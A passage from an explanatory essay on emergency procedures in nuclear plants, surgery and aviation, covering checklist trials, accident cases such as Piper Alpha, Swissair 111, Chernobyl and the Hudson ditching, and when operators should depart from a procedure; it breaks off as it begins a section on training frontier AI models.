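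The IAEA's 2019 guide replaced one from 2009. In slides for a training course in Japan, the IAEA (2024) lists the lessons from Fukushima that were incorporated into the newer guide. They include the need for movable equipment to supply electricity and cooling water, equipment that can survive accident conditions, and reliable communication. They also address the transfer of responsibility, who makes decisions and what qualifications they need, and sites with several reactors.

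Movable equipment applies the logic of symptom-based procedures to hardware. A portable pump can put water into a reactor whatever disabled the installed pumps, just as a restoration procedure works regardless of the accident's cause. Both still require some foresight. For the pump, somebody has to store it where a flood cannot reach it, fit a connection for its hose, and train people to attach it in the dark.

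The lessons about responsibility and decision-making are process rules. They would apply even to an accident nothing like Fukushima, because a writer who doesn't know what will happen to the core can still foresee that authority will have to pass from one group to another. The IAEA guide also covers fuel anywhere on the site, particularly in the reactor and the storage pool, so it includes a danger not covered by a set of functions like Farley's.

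The agency's 2019 guide is still current. It contains recommendations, while separate requirements oblige a plant's operating organisation to establish an accident management programme, review it periodically and revise it when necessary. The programme must cover accidents more severe than those the plant was designed to withstand. These standards bind countries directly only for work that the agency assists, and each national regulator decides how to apply them, particularly to older plants.

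Symptom-based procedures are now normal practice, though their scope varies. The IAEA's *Development and Review of Plant Specific Emergency Operating Procedures* (2006) treats emergency procedures as essential for preventing core damage in accidents within and beyond the plant's design. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the generic procedures of the American-led owners' group for boiling water reactors are based on instrument readings and are not limited to accidents that analysts have calculated. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, describes state-oriented emergency procedures for the events in a reactor's safety case and treats severe accident management separately.

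A sound method does not guarantee that a particular plant's procedures are usable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent teams to check the upgraded procedures at 28 plants. According to *Task HF4*, the NRC used the results to plan inspections of the remaining plants and published the lessons, but set no new requirements.

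## Testing procedures against foreseen and unforeseen emergencies

Inspecting an emergency procedure can confirm that it is clear and complete, but not that it helps people in an emergency. Researchers have studied whether procedures help by putting teams through simulated emergencies and examining pilots' reports of real ones. The results depend heavily on whether the procedure's writers had provided for the emergency that occurred.

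### Crises that are rare for the team but known to medicine

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are fairly common across a large hospital, but any one nurse or anaesthetist rarely faces them. They belong in the bottom left cell of the grid, because doctors have worked out how to respond and the staff who must carry out the response have had little practice.

Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested whether checklists help operating-room teams handle crises. Seventeen teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals worked through 106 crises in a simulated operating room. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with a set of checklists and the rest from memory. According to AHRQ (2013), the US government agency that funded the trial, the crises included cardiac arrest, a severe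 allergic reaction, and bleeding followed by an irregular heartbeat.

HealthDay reported that teams missed 6% of life-saving steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. After statistical adjustment, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one. Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked under both conditions, so the result can't be due to better teams getting the checklists. Afterwards, 97% of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

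The checklists listed recommended steps and the trial measured whether teams carried out such steps, so it shows that people with a list do more of what experts advise. Whether more patients would survive depends on how good the advice is, and it is reasonable to rely on that advice for a crisis as well studied as cardiac arrest. The teams had checklists for the kinds of crisis they faced, so the trial did not test what happens in a crisis that no list covers.

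### When a checklist makes less difference

Most later studies have also found benefits, but their size varies widely. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) summarises two other simulation studies. In a simulated intensive care unit, teams with checklists performed nine key items, compared with seven for teams without them. On a simulated surgical ward, the share of critical steps that staff left out fell from 33% to 10%.

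The effect was smaller in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (2022), in which 80 teams of doctors training as specialists handled 240 simulated emergencies. A written aid reduced the risk of missing an essential step by 9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. These figures imply that teams missed about 60% of the essential steps without an aid and about half with one.

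This is partly because some teams did not use the aid they were given. When the researchers took into account whether teams had followed the trial plan, the reduction was 17 points. That comparison is less reliable because the aids were assigned at random but their use was not, and the teams that used them may have been better organised anyway. Teams picked the wrong aid in 4% of cases, a risk whenever a collection contains more than one procedure.

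A 2021 trial in primary care, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, had a more discouraging result. Teams with access to three crisis checklists performed no better than teams without them, except that they were quicker to give enough glucose or glucagon to a patient in a coma from low blood sugar. Many of the difficulties were physical. In 10% of the cases where a patient lacked oxygen, the team had trouble connecting the mask's tubing to the regulator and starting the flow. In 76% of cases, people did not use the adrenaline auto-injector properly.

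The checklist instruction "give oxygen" supplies a rule, but these teams also lacked the practised movements needed to follow it. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 seconds in the second. The drop suggests that handling the equipment once helped these teams more than the written checklist did, although the two scenarios may have differed in other ways.

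All of these results come from simulations, because real emergencies in the operating room are too rare and unpredictable for researchers to wait for them. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes a planned study of checklists in real emergencies in a hospital emergency department.

### Textbook emergencies in the air, and the rest

Aviation has evidence from real emergencies, though it is less tidy. Anyone who works in American aviation can report a safety incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched its database for emergencies pilots reported between January 1999 and July 2000. They found slightly over 250 reports and kept 107. Most of the others described pilots straying from an assigned course or heading.

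Burian and Barshi called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single malfunction, crews practised it intensively in the simulator, and a well-written checklist existed for it. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) contains the full breakdown.

| | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Textbook emergency** | 19 (86%) | 3 (14%) | 22 |
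| **Other emergency** | 6 (7%) | 79 (93%) | 85 |

The contrast exaggerates how badly crews did in emergencies the textbook didn't cover. Burian and Barshi counted an emergency as handled well if the crew worked well together and the procedures were well written, easy to use and used as intended. An emergency without a suitable checklist could hardly meet that standard, however well the pilots flew. The 79 cases in the bottom row include some where only the written materials were at fault, so 7% is not the rate at which crews cope with unusual emergencies.

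The reports are also voluntary and unverified, and Burian and colleagues note that people typically submit them when something has gone wrong. A crew that handled a familiar fault smoothly may have seen no reason to report it, so the 22 textbook cases do not show that a fifth of all emergencies are textbook cases. Selection could also distort the comparison between the two rows, for example if pilots reported unusual emergencies mainly when they wanted to complain about a checklist.

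Even without these problems, nobody could tell from the table how much the checklists contributed. Textbook emergencies had better checklists, more practice and usually only one fault, any of which would have made them easier to handle. After a first engine shutdown in 20 years of flying, one pilot wrote that "it felt like I had done it a thousand times before" and credited the simulator. Practice had made a rare event familiar to this pilot, moving it from the bottom left cell of the grid to the top left.

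### What was missing from the checklists

Most of the problems pilots described could have been foreseen. One crew found no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Another lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and followed a checklist meant only for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Crews following a checklist for smoke in the cockpit had to switch off two fans, one of which was the main source of cooling for the electronics when the aircraft was on the ground.

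In another case, a warning came on before take-off. The emergency checklist described it as a maintenance matter, so the crew departed. They then consulted a second document and read that mechanics should have dealt with the problem before departure. Each document may have looked sound to an inspector who read it alone.

Other crews had the right procedure but no guidance on when to give up on it. One crew whose landing gear would not extend completed the procedure six times in a row, much like the operator who keeps cleaning the pump's strainer. When an emergency involved several faults, crews had to decide which to deal with first. One pilot heard circuit breakers popping "like a popcorn machine" as the electrical system failed, and had to work out which instruments and brakes would still be available for landing.

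A crew can also run out of time to work through the checklists. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory, in the 13 minutes before they landed. One of the pilots had time to look at the written versions only twice.

Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, later compared 11 emergency handbooks from seven North American airlines, covering five types of aircraft, to look for gaps. She gave three likely reasons for a missing checklist: engineers may have judged the event too improbable, pilots may have to react too fast to read anything, or somebody may have overlooked it.

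None of the handbooks covered the loss of all hydraulic systems, probably because it was considered too unlikely. Under American guidance, a failure is extremely improbable if its chance is about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Yet United Airlines Flight 232 lost all its hydraulics in 1989, when an engine broke apart. An estimate that small is reliable only if engineers have thought of every way the systems could fail together, so it has the same weakness as a list of foreseen accidents.

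When one airline's handbook covered a danger that another's left out for the same type of aircraft, the omission seemed more likely to be an oversight. For instance, some handbooks listed a fuel leak as a possible cause of certain warnings, while others for the same aircraft did not. Comparing handbooks is a cheap test that needs no simulator, but it can't reveal a danger that every handbook omits.

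None of the checklists for the loss of both engines sent pilots straight to the steps for an emergency landing or ditching if the engines failed close to the ground. Burian published this finding five years after an airliner lost both engines soon after take-off from New York and ditched in the Hudson River. The checklist writers had foreseen the loss of both engines, but they seem to have pictured it happening at high altitude, where a crew has time to try to restart them.

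### A reactor leak that the procedures led away from

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested crews who had a full set of symptom-based procedures on events that the procedures handled imperfectly. Two American power companies each agreed to run the events in one plant's full-scale simulator during regular retraining. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, most with four or five members. The researchers analysed videotapes of 38 cases to find anything a crew did or said that no procedure step called for, such as checking a gauge to test an idea.

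Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies. In one, the steam generators lost their water supply, and a leaking relief valve on the pressurizer complicated the emergency. In the other, the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit leaked into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after a shutdown and lies partly outside the containment building.

At the second plant, this leak spread through three systems. The rising pressure opened a relief valve, which sent radioactive water into a tank inside the containment. The tank burst, and the radiation made the event look like an ordinary leak inside the building. Then a heat exchanger broke, and reactor water escaped into a third system, which cools pumps and other equipment.

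The plant had a procedure for a leak into the residual heat removal system. Crews could reach it from the general procedure for a loss of coolant, at a step where they checked for radiation in the auxiliary building next door. Roth and colleagues timed the event so that radiation would not appear there until the crew had passed that step, and the rules for using the procedures gave the crew no reason to go back. They also suppressed the alarm that would have pointed most directly to the affected system.

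Two crews knew too much about the event in advance, so the analysis covered the other nine. Six of these reached the step too early, when there was no radiation to find. Two more never reached it because an earlier step had already sent them to another procedure. Only one crew got to the right procedure by the prescribed route.

The crews noticed that something did not fit. Five remarked early on that if so much water was escaping into the containment, it should have been getting wetter and its pressure rising faster. Seven noticed the trouble in the burst tank and reviewed the pipes that could be feeding it, which led them to abnormal pressure readings in the residual heat removal system. One crew later explained that they had considered each source in turn and chosen the one with the largest relief valve because the reactor was losing so much water.

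All nine crews eventually realised that system had a problem. Seven closed off the affected part of it, five of them based on their own reasoning. At least seven also isolated the broken heat exchanger. Three crews opened the procedure for the leak even though they had not met the condition for entering it, and at least six consulted diagrams of the pipework. The procedure writers had foreseen the first leak, so these crews were using their understanding of the plant partly to find a rule that already existed.

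Another crew got stuck in a potentially endless loop between two procedures. While a certain pump was running, it slightly more than made up for the leak, so the pressure rose and the first procedure directed the crew to a second one, which required them to stop the pump. The pressure then fell, and the second procedure directed them back to the start of the first, which required them to restart it. The shift technical advisor noticed the loop and suggested leaving the pump off, so that the pressure would be falling when they next reached the step that depended on pressure and they could continue to the procedure for cooling the reactor down.

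A specialist in the procedures later told the researchers that it would have been better to restart the pump and ignore the instruction to change procedures. Either way, the crew had to know what the steps were for. No single step was wrong, and a reviewer checking the two procedures one at a time would probably have missed the loop between them.

### How many crews failed

In each of the four scenarios, at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem and so did not take the right action. Roth and colleagues put the failure rate at about 10%, but this figure is rough because only eight to eleven crews took part in each scenario. If one crew in nine fails, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to nearly 50%. In the first plant's version of the steam generator emergency, three of the eight crews never identified the leaking relief valve, so 10% is too low for that part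 of the task.

The crew that had the most trouble with the spreading leak had much of the information it needed. The shift supervisor saw that the tank had burst but did not tell the others. The operator directing the procedures had heard that part of the residual heat removal system was "out of service" and took this to mean it was already closed off. Nobody corrected the misunderstanding, and the crew never isolated the broken heat exchanger.

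Across the experiment, crews that did better technically also got higher ratings for communication, coordination and adaptability. But all of these ratings came from one person, the study's lead author, who had watched the same videotapes to assess technical performance.

The steam generator emergency exposed a different weakness. At the first plant, crews had to block an automatic safety system that injects water into the reactor. A caution in the procedure said they might need to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". The leaking valve steadily worsened conditions, yet most crews held back. Six of the eight later said they had believed they could not act until they met an explicit criterion in a procedure. The procedure's writers had meant to leave the decision to the operators' judgement, but the operators had learned to work by exact criteria and thought the caution referred to one.

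Crews at the second plant used their discretion better. After they restored the water supply, their procedures directed them back to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have undone this work. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The background document for the procedures had warned that operators would need judgement at this point.

Failing to understand the event did not put the simulated plants in serious danger. If the crews had followed the procedures to the letter, they would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage, although conditions would have become considerably worse first. The 10% is therefore an estimate of how often crews misunderstand a difficult event, and the chance of severe core damage would be much lower.

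### Three views of what procedures are for

Roth and colleagues considered three ways to interpret these results. One was that procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, which would make each difficulty a defect for the writers to correct. Some defects could be corrected easily. The procedure at the first plant told crews to "try" to find and isolate the leak without saying how, and a writer could add the missing instructions. A problem that depends on whether radiation reaches a building before or after the crew reaches a certain line of the procedure is much harder to correct, because the order varies with the size of the leak and the speed of the crew.

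On another view, emergency procedures are meant to prevent core damage whatever has happened, not to provide the best response to a particular fault. If so, the crews' reasoning was unnecessary and perhaps undesirable.

Roth and colleagues favour a third view, that a nuclear plant is too complicated for procedure writers to anticipate everything, so operators will sometimes have to assess the situation and plan a response themselves. They cite real incidents in which several faults combined in ways nobody had foreseen. They acknowledge that their own results do not settle the matter.

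The experiment could not have settled the question, because no group of crews was told to follow the procedures by rote. Without such a group, nobody can say how much the crews' reasoning helped, or how often it would have made things worse. The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so they show that crews can need to reason even when they have good procedures, but not how often this happens. The second and third views are compatible, since a crew that finds the leak early relies less on the safety net.

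### Separating familiarity from foresight

Foreseen emergencies are usually also familiar, since airlines train pilots most heavily on the emergencies for which they have checklists. The pilot reports therefore cannot show whether foresight or familiarity matters more. The surgical trial gives some evidence about foresight alone, because the crises were equally unfamiliar whether or not a team had the checklists. The checklists reduced missed steps by about three quarters.

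The reactor crews were in nearly the opposite position. They knew their plant well and had practised with its procedures, but the procedures either lacked the steps to the right answer or kept crews from reaching them. Most crews found the answer anyway. They worked in groups, with diagrams to consult and procedures that kept the core covered in the meantime. A pilot with a failing electrical system and four minutes to landing has much less help, so it would be unwise to expect nine out of ten crews to succeed whenever a procedure gives no further guidance.

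None of these studies directly tests people facing an event nobody had foreseen. An experimenter who programs a fault into a simulator has foreseen it, so Roth and colleagues could surprise their crews only with faults they themselves understood. The pilot reports come closer because nobody planned the faults, but a procedure writer could have filled most of the gaps the pilots complained about.

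Testers can still make simulated events less like the ones the procedure's writer had in mind. They can run a listed fault at an unusual moment, such as during taxiing or just after take-off. They can delay a symptom until the crew has passed the step that checks for it, combine two faults that the manual covers separately, or make a gauge give a false reading. It also helps if someone other than the writer chooses the faults, because a writer who overlooked a danger in the procedure will probably overlook it in the test too.

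## Deciding when to leave a procedure, and training for it

At one of the plants in Roth and colleagues' experiment, most crews rightly skipped procedure steps that would have undone their own work. In other cases, people have caused a disaster by leaving a sound procedure. People in an emergency often cannot tell whether leaving the procedure would be right or disastrous.

### Two models of procedures

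Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes two models of procedures that organisations follow, usually without stating them. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out way to do a job and therefore the safest. Following it is simple if-then work, and doing so keeps work safe. On this view, to become safer, an organisation should teach people the procedures and make sure they comply.

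In the second model, a procedure is one of several resources that people use to get a job done. It cannot specify every circumstance in which it applies, so people need skill to judge whether it fits and how to adapt it, and safety results from that skill. The organisation should find out why practice differs from the written procedures and help people get better at adapting them.

Dekker prefers the second model, for four reasons. People depart from procedures about as often before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding a violation beforehand does little to explain the accident. In some jobs nobody can follow all the rules and still finish, which is why working to rule is an effective form of protest. Naval aircraft carriers have a remarkable safety record even though their crews have written down little of what they do. Following a rule can also kill people. In the 1949 Mann Gulch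 forest fire, according to Dekker, the firefighters who died were those who followed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

The first reason would be the most persuasive, but Dekker cites other researchers for it and gives no figures. The aircraft carriers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an experienced deck crew may have many unwritten rules. Its record shows only that people can work safely without written rules.

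Whichever model an organisation holds, its staff can fail in two opposite ways. They may keep to a procedure that no longer fits and get blamed for being inflexible, or they may adapt it without knowing enough, make things worse, and get blamed for deviating. Dekker argues that stricter enforcement only exchanges one failure for the other. People under pressure to comply will want more evidence before they adapt, and gathering it takes time. But if an organisation allows people to adapt without giving them the skill to do it well, more adaptations will fail.

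James Reason describes mistaken compliance and two ways of breaking rules in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. Mistaken circumvention is breaking a good rule with a bad result, and a correct violation is breaking a bad rule with a good result.

### Piper Alpha and Swissair 111

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 people died (Vielvoye, 1990). The emergency procedures required everyone to gather in the galley, in the accommodation block near the top of the platform. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* recounts that most of the men gathered in the block to wait for rescue. The galley lay in the path of a later fireball, and Reason writes that most of those who complied died. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, at least 81 men were sheltering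 in the main accommodation module when it slid into the sea, and nobody inside survived. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat.

Gathering in one place is usually sensible because it lets somebody count heads and organise an evacuation. On Piper Alpha, nobody organised one. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that fewer people might have died in the accommodation if somebody had given them instructions, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). But the men inside had no safe alternative to staying. One survivor jumped from about 170 feet above the sea. The divers' escape shows that leaving could work, but we cannot tell from survivors' accounts how many others died trying.

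Dekker's example of following a procedure for too long is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998 on its way from New York to Geneva, killing all 229 people on board. The pilots smelled something odd in the cockpit and then saw smoke. Drawing on a 1999 newspaper article, Dekker describes a co-pilot who wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, and a captain who insisted on working through the smoke checklists and put off deciding about the fuel.

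The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigated the crash. Its timeline shows how little time the crew had.

| Minutes and seconds after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:36 | The pilots see smoke in the cockpit |
| 3:37 | They ask to divert |
| 4:58 | They choose Halifax |
| 10:16 | They decide to dump fuel |
| 13:07 | They switch off power to the cabin, a checklist step |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects and other systems start to fail |
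| 14:04 | They declare an emergency |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The checklists were poorly suited to this emergency. The TSB's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that Swissair had one checklist for smoke from the air conditioning, for crews who were certain of the source, and another for smoke of unknown origin. The manufacturer had merged the two in its own manual in 1993, but Swissair kept them separate because the second cut power to many systems and made the aircraft harder to fly. Crews therefore had to diagnose the source first, as nuclear plant operators did under the old event-based procedures. This crew attributed the smoke to the air conditioning, but a fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling, where the aircraft had no detectors.

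The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), which reproduces the board's formal findings, reports that a smoke checklist of this kind could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete. The crew had about that long to live, or less. The need to prepare for a landing came at the end of the checklist.

The investigation nevertheless undermines Dekker's use of the case. The fire left too little time for an approach and landing at Halifax from any point after the first smell. The TSB's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* adds that even a descent begun as soon as the pilots asked to divert would not have saved the aircraft. The board considered the pilots' decision to divert timely, and listed the faults in the checklists as risks, not causes. The crew faced the dilemma Dekker describes, because they could not know how bad the fire was, but there is no good reason to think the co-pilot's plan would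 have worked.

### Chernobyl

In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a device that engineers hoped would run the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a power failure and the start of the diesel generators. In Reason's account, the test plan itself told the operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system. Then one of them mistakenly let the reactor's power fall too low. Below about a quarter of full power, this type of reactor was dangerous because extra steam in the cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, producing more heat and still more steam. The operators carried on, shutting down one safety system after another so that the engineers could repeat the test, and the reactor exploded.

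Reason classes most of these actions as mistaken circumventions by operators who apparently did not understand the reactor's basic physics. He only partly blames the operators, because their managers had given them a task that was beyond their experience and that nobody could complete without breaking rules. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers blamed the reactor's design more than the first accounts had.

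The Piper Alpha divers broke rules to leave a refuge that had stopped protecting them, whereas the operators broke rules to finish a test, switching off protection that was preventing them from doing so. Reason thinks the operators had probably broken rules before without coming to harm. Dekker describes how such successes mislead people. Each time they go a little further from the written rule and succeed, that becomes the new normal, and the next departure again seems small.

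### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 climbing away from LaGuardia Airport in New York flew into a flock of geese and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. It got no higher than about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The captain called for the checklist for the loss of both engines 17 seconds after the birds struck, and roughly three minutes later the aircraft was in the Hudson River.

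According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. The company had not considered a version for low altitude. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to restore. The crew got through about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

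The NTSB still thought the crew had picked the right checklist, since no other in the handbook fit the situation better. But the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, immediately after the strike, although the checklist put this step after the first attempts to restart the main engines. This kept the electrical power on, which preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling.

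The captain also chose the river over a runway. In simulator tests, pilots who turned towards an airport immediately after the strike landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. They failed in one further attempt, which included a 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and decide what to do. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival, and all 155 people on board lived.

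The captain thought he was holding the recommended gliding speed, but the aircraft flew more slowly than that for most of the descent. This contributed to a hard touchdown that damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload.

One pilot in this crew worked through part of the checklist in case an engine could be restarted, while the other flew the aircraft and looked for somewhere to land. Splitting the work this way gives some protection against both of Dekker's failures, but it takes at least two people, and each has to know what the other is doing.

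The NTSB warned that pilots can get "stuck" in a checklist and keep carrying out steps that no longer suit the emergency. It recommended considering "gates" in guidelines for checklist writers. A gate is a step that makes the crew check whether they should still be following that part of the checklist. For example, it could send them straight to the landing steps if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. Leaving part of a procedure then becomes rule-based work, and the writer can plan for a low aircraft without foreseeing why it is low.

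### Illustration: how sure to be before departing

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. The numbers are invented.

- p is the probability that the procedure does not fit the situation.
- q is the probability that improvisation works if the procedure does not fit.
- L is the loss from keeping to a procedure that does not fit.
- D is the loss from departing from a procedure that does fit.

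Someone who keeps to the procedure loses L if it doesn't fit, so their expected loss is p·L. Someone who departs loses L only if the procedure doesn't fit and their improvisation also fails. If the procedure was right after all, they lose D. Their expected loss is p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·D. Departing is therefore the better choice when

p·q·L > (1 − p)·D

or, rearranged, when p is greater than D/(D + q·L).

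Suppose L is 100, D is 10 and q is 0.5. The threshold is then 10/60, or 1/6, so a person should leave the procedure once they think there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is wrong, well before they can be sure. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 (17%) |
| Training raises q to 0.9 | 1/10 (10%) |
| Punishment doubles D to 20 | 2/7 (29%) |
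| Delay lowers q to 0.1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| The rule guards against a disaster, so D is 100 | 2/3 (67%) |
| The departure is easy to reverse, so D is 1 | 1/51 (2%) |

Punishment makes a wrong departure worse for the person deciding, but does not change the physical harm it would do. If the chance that the procedure is wrong lies between 1/6 and 2/7, workers who fear punishment will keep to it, even though departing would reduce the expected harm. This example puts numbers on Dekker's argument about enforcement. It also shows why he recommends building up skill, which makes departures more likely to succeed and therefore worthwhile in more situations.

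The row for delay resembles the simulated return to LaGuardia. A crew that waits may become more certain that the checklist doesn't fit, but its alternatives disappear in the meantime. If q falls to zero, as it apparently had for a landing at Halifax, the threshold rises to 1 and leaving the checklist gains nothing.

The last two rows show how Chernobyl differed from the captain's early start of the auxiliary power unit. Starting the unit would have done almost no harm if the engines had recovered, so he needed very little evidence to justify it. The Chernobyl operators were removing protection against an explosion and should have wanted overwhelming evidence that the rules were wrong, but they had none.

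The formula assumes that a failed improvisation is no worse than keeping to the wrong procedure. When it is worse, as it often is, the threshold should be higher. Pilots in a smoke-filled cockpit also cannot estimate p precisely. The calculation is more useful to managers, who influence q through training and D through discipline and have time to think about both.

### Cues that a procedure has stopped fitting

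People in an emergency need something they can notice. The accidents above and the tests in simulators suggest several cues:

- **The situation differs from the one the writer had in mind.** The A320 was at 3,000 feet with a checklist for 20,000.
- **The remaining steps will take longer than the time left.** A 20-minute checklist cannot be the whole response to a fire of unknown size.
- **A step has not had its expected effect, and the procedure offers only the same step again.** One airline crew completed a landing gear procedure six times.
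- **The readings contradict the diagnosis.** Several of the reactor crews noticed that the containment was staying too dry for the leak they were supposed to have.
- **The next step would undo something that is working,** or would lead back to a step the crew has already completed.
- **The procedure depends on help or instructions that have not come.** The men in the Piper Alpha accommodation were waiting for both.
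- **The place or state that the procedure treats as safe is becoming more dangerous.**

Nobody has tested this list, and such cues are easier to see in hindsight. A single cue is a reason to question the procedure, and perhaps to start preparing an alternative, but it may not justify abandoning the procedure. Inconvenience is not a cue, because a rule that prevents people from finishing on time may be doing what its writer intended. Before switching off a safeguard, a person should be able to explain what it protects against and what will provide that protection instead. By Reason's account, the Chernobyl operators could not have done so.

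### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

Pilots often practise emergencies in a form that hides these cues. US Airways trained its pilots once, during initial training, for the loss of both engines at 25,000 feet. At least one engine always restarted, and the exercise usually ended by 8,000 feet, so nobody had to land without power. According to the TSB, Swissair's syllabus for one smoke exercise specified that the smoke would clear when the crew turned a switch to a particular position. Pilots in both exercises learned the correct steps and that those steps work.

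Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well such training carries over to unfamiliar situations. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the experiment, in which 18 active Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator. The emergencies included a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they hadn't met before.

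The pilots knew what to do in each emergency, since they had just done it, but they seem to have lacked practice in recognising it. When pilots know beforehand which emergency a drill will involve, they practise only the "then" half of an if-then rule. Geven similarly said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms.

The experiment had no group with different training, so it cannot show that varied practice would have helped. Casner and his colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, and part of the difference may have come from the unfamiliar versions being harder in themselves. All of these emergencies had known remedies, so the pilots' difficulties are a warning about the bottom left cell of the grid, where a rule exists but the performer is new to the situation, as well as about events nobody foresaw.

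### Practising with variety

An experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands compared two ways of training airline pilots to handle engine and rudder failures. Twenty pilots practised in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type unfamiliar to most of them. Each flew 14 runs, which took about half an hour. Ten were told in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated near-identical runs in blocks. The other ten faced the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side of the failed engine. They learned what had gone wrong only after the first run of each pair.

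All the pilots then faced a combination of failures they had not practised. One engine lost most of its power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. With more thrust on one side, the aircraft tended to roll and turn, and at low speed the controls could no longer counteract this. The pilots had to work out that they should either keep their speed up while landing or use little power and descend steeply.

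Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. In the predictable-practice group, four pilots lost control in the air, and three pilots responded to losing control of the roll by adding power, which made the problem worse.

This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but the groups were small and not fully randomised. The researchers moved three pilots to the predictable group to balance experience, which if anything should have favoured that group. The test also came soon after the practice, so the study could not measure how long the benefit lasts.

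In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gave a false reading, a failure unrelated to those the pilots had practised, and the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice seems to have given pilots a better mental model, in Rasmussen's terms, of how thrust, speed and control interact, which they could then apply to a new combination. It did not make them better at handling surprises in general.

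The varied group took longer to identify some failures during practice, so an airline that judged training by how smoothly pilots performed in the session could easily choose the method that prepares them less well.

### Startle, and preparing for it

Surprise may also disrupt the flying itself. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, found words such as "startled", "froze" and "tunnel vision" in 2,642 of 38,655 reports to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots lost control of the aircraft in 7.1% of these, compared with 3.0% of the others. Fatigue and high workload were also more common in the reports with such words.

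These voluntary reports cannot show that startle caused the loss of control, because losing control of an aircraft is itself startling. The study also did not examine training. Startle appeared in a similar share of reports from every phase of flight, between 5.9% and 8.2%, which may be the study's most useful result for trainers. Exercises that put every surprise just after take-off or just before landing would leave out much of the flight.

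Sharma and Ganuthula note that European regulators now require training for startle and surprise. Some researchers have proposed a short procedure for handling them. In one version, pilots take a breath and relax their shoulders, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, make a plan and carry it out. These are process rules, so they apply whatever has gone wrong. But they take up seconds and attention, and a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall has to deal with that first.

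Reason thinks mental preparedness is one of the most important factors in improvising well. Some operators habitually imagine how small faults they have seen or read about could combine into an accident. Simulators let a team do this together. Reason believes several near-disasters, including the Apollo 13 mission, were recovered because somebody had asked what would happen if several unlikely events combined, and had tried it on a simulator.

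Dekker concedes that how to teach people to adapt well "remains elusive", but gives one practical example. Pilots who are surprised or very busy drop some tasks, and an airline can teach them which to drop first. Crews that have practised this can start freeing up time to diagnose a problem before they know what has gone wrong.

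## Sorting the tasks of training a frontier model

Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades of accidents to learn from, and have put much of what they learned into procedures. Developers of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached, have far less experience. Nobody appears to have published a classification of their work by Rasmussen's levels, so the one below is inferred from public accounts of training runs. These accounts are an imperfect guide because the most detailed ones describe open models that are less capable than the best closed ones. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) also warns that published reports show only what worked.

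### What a training run involves

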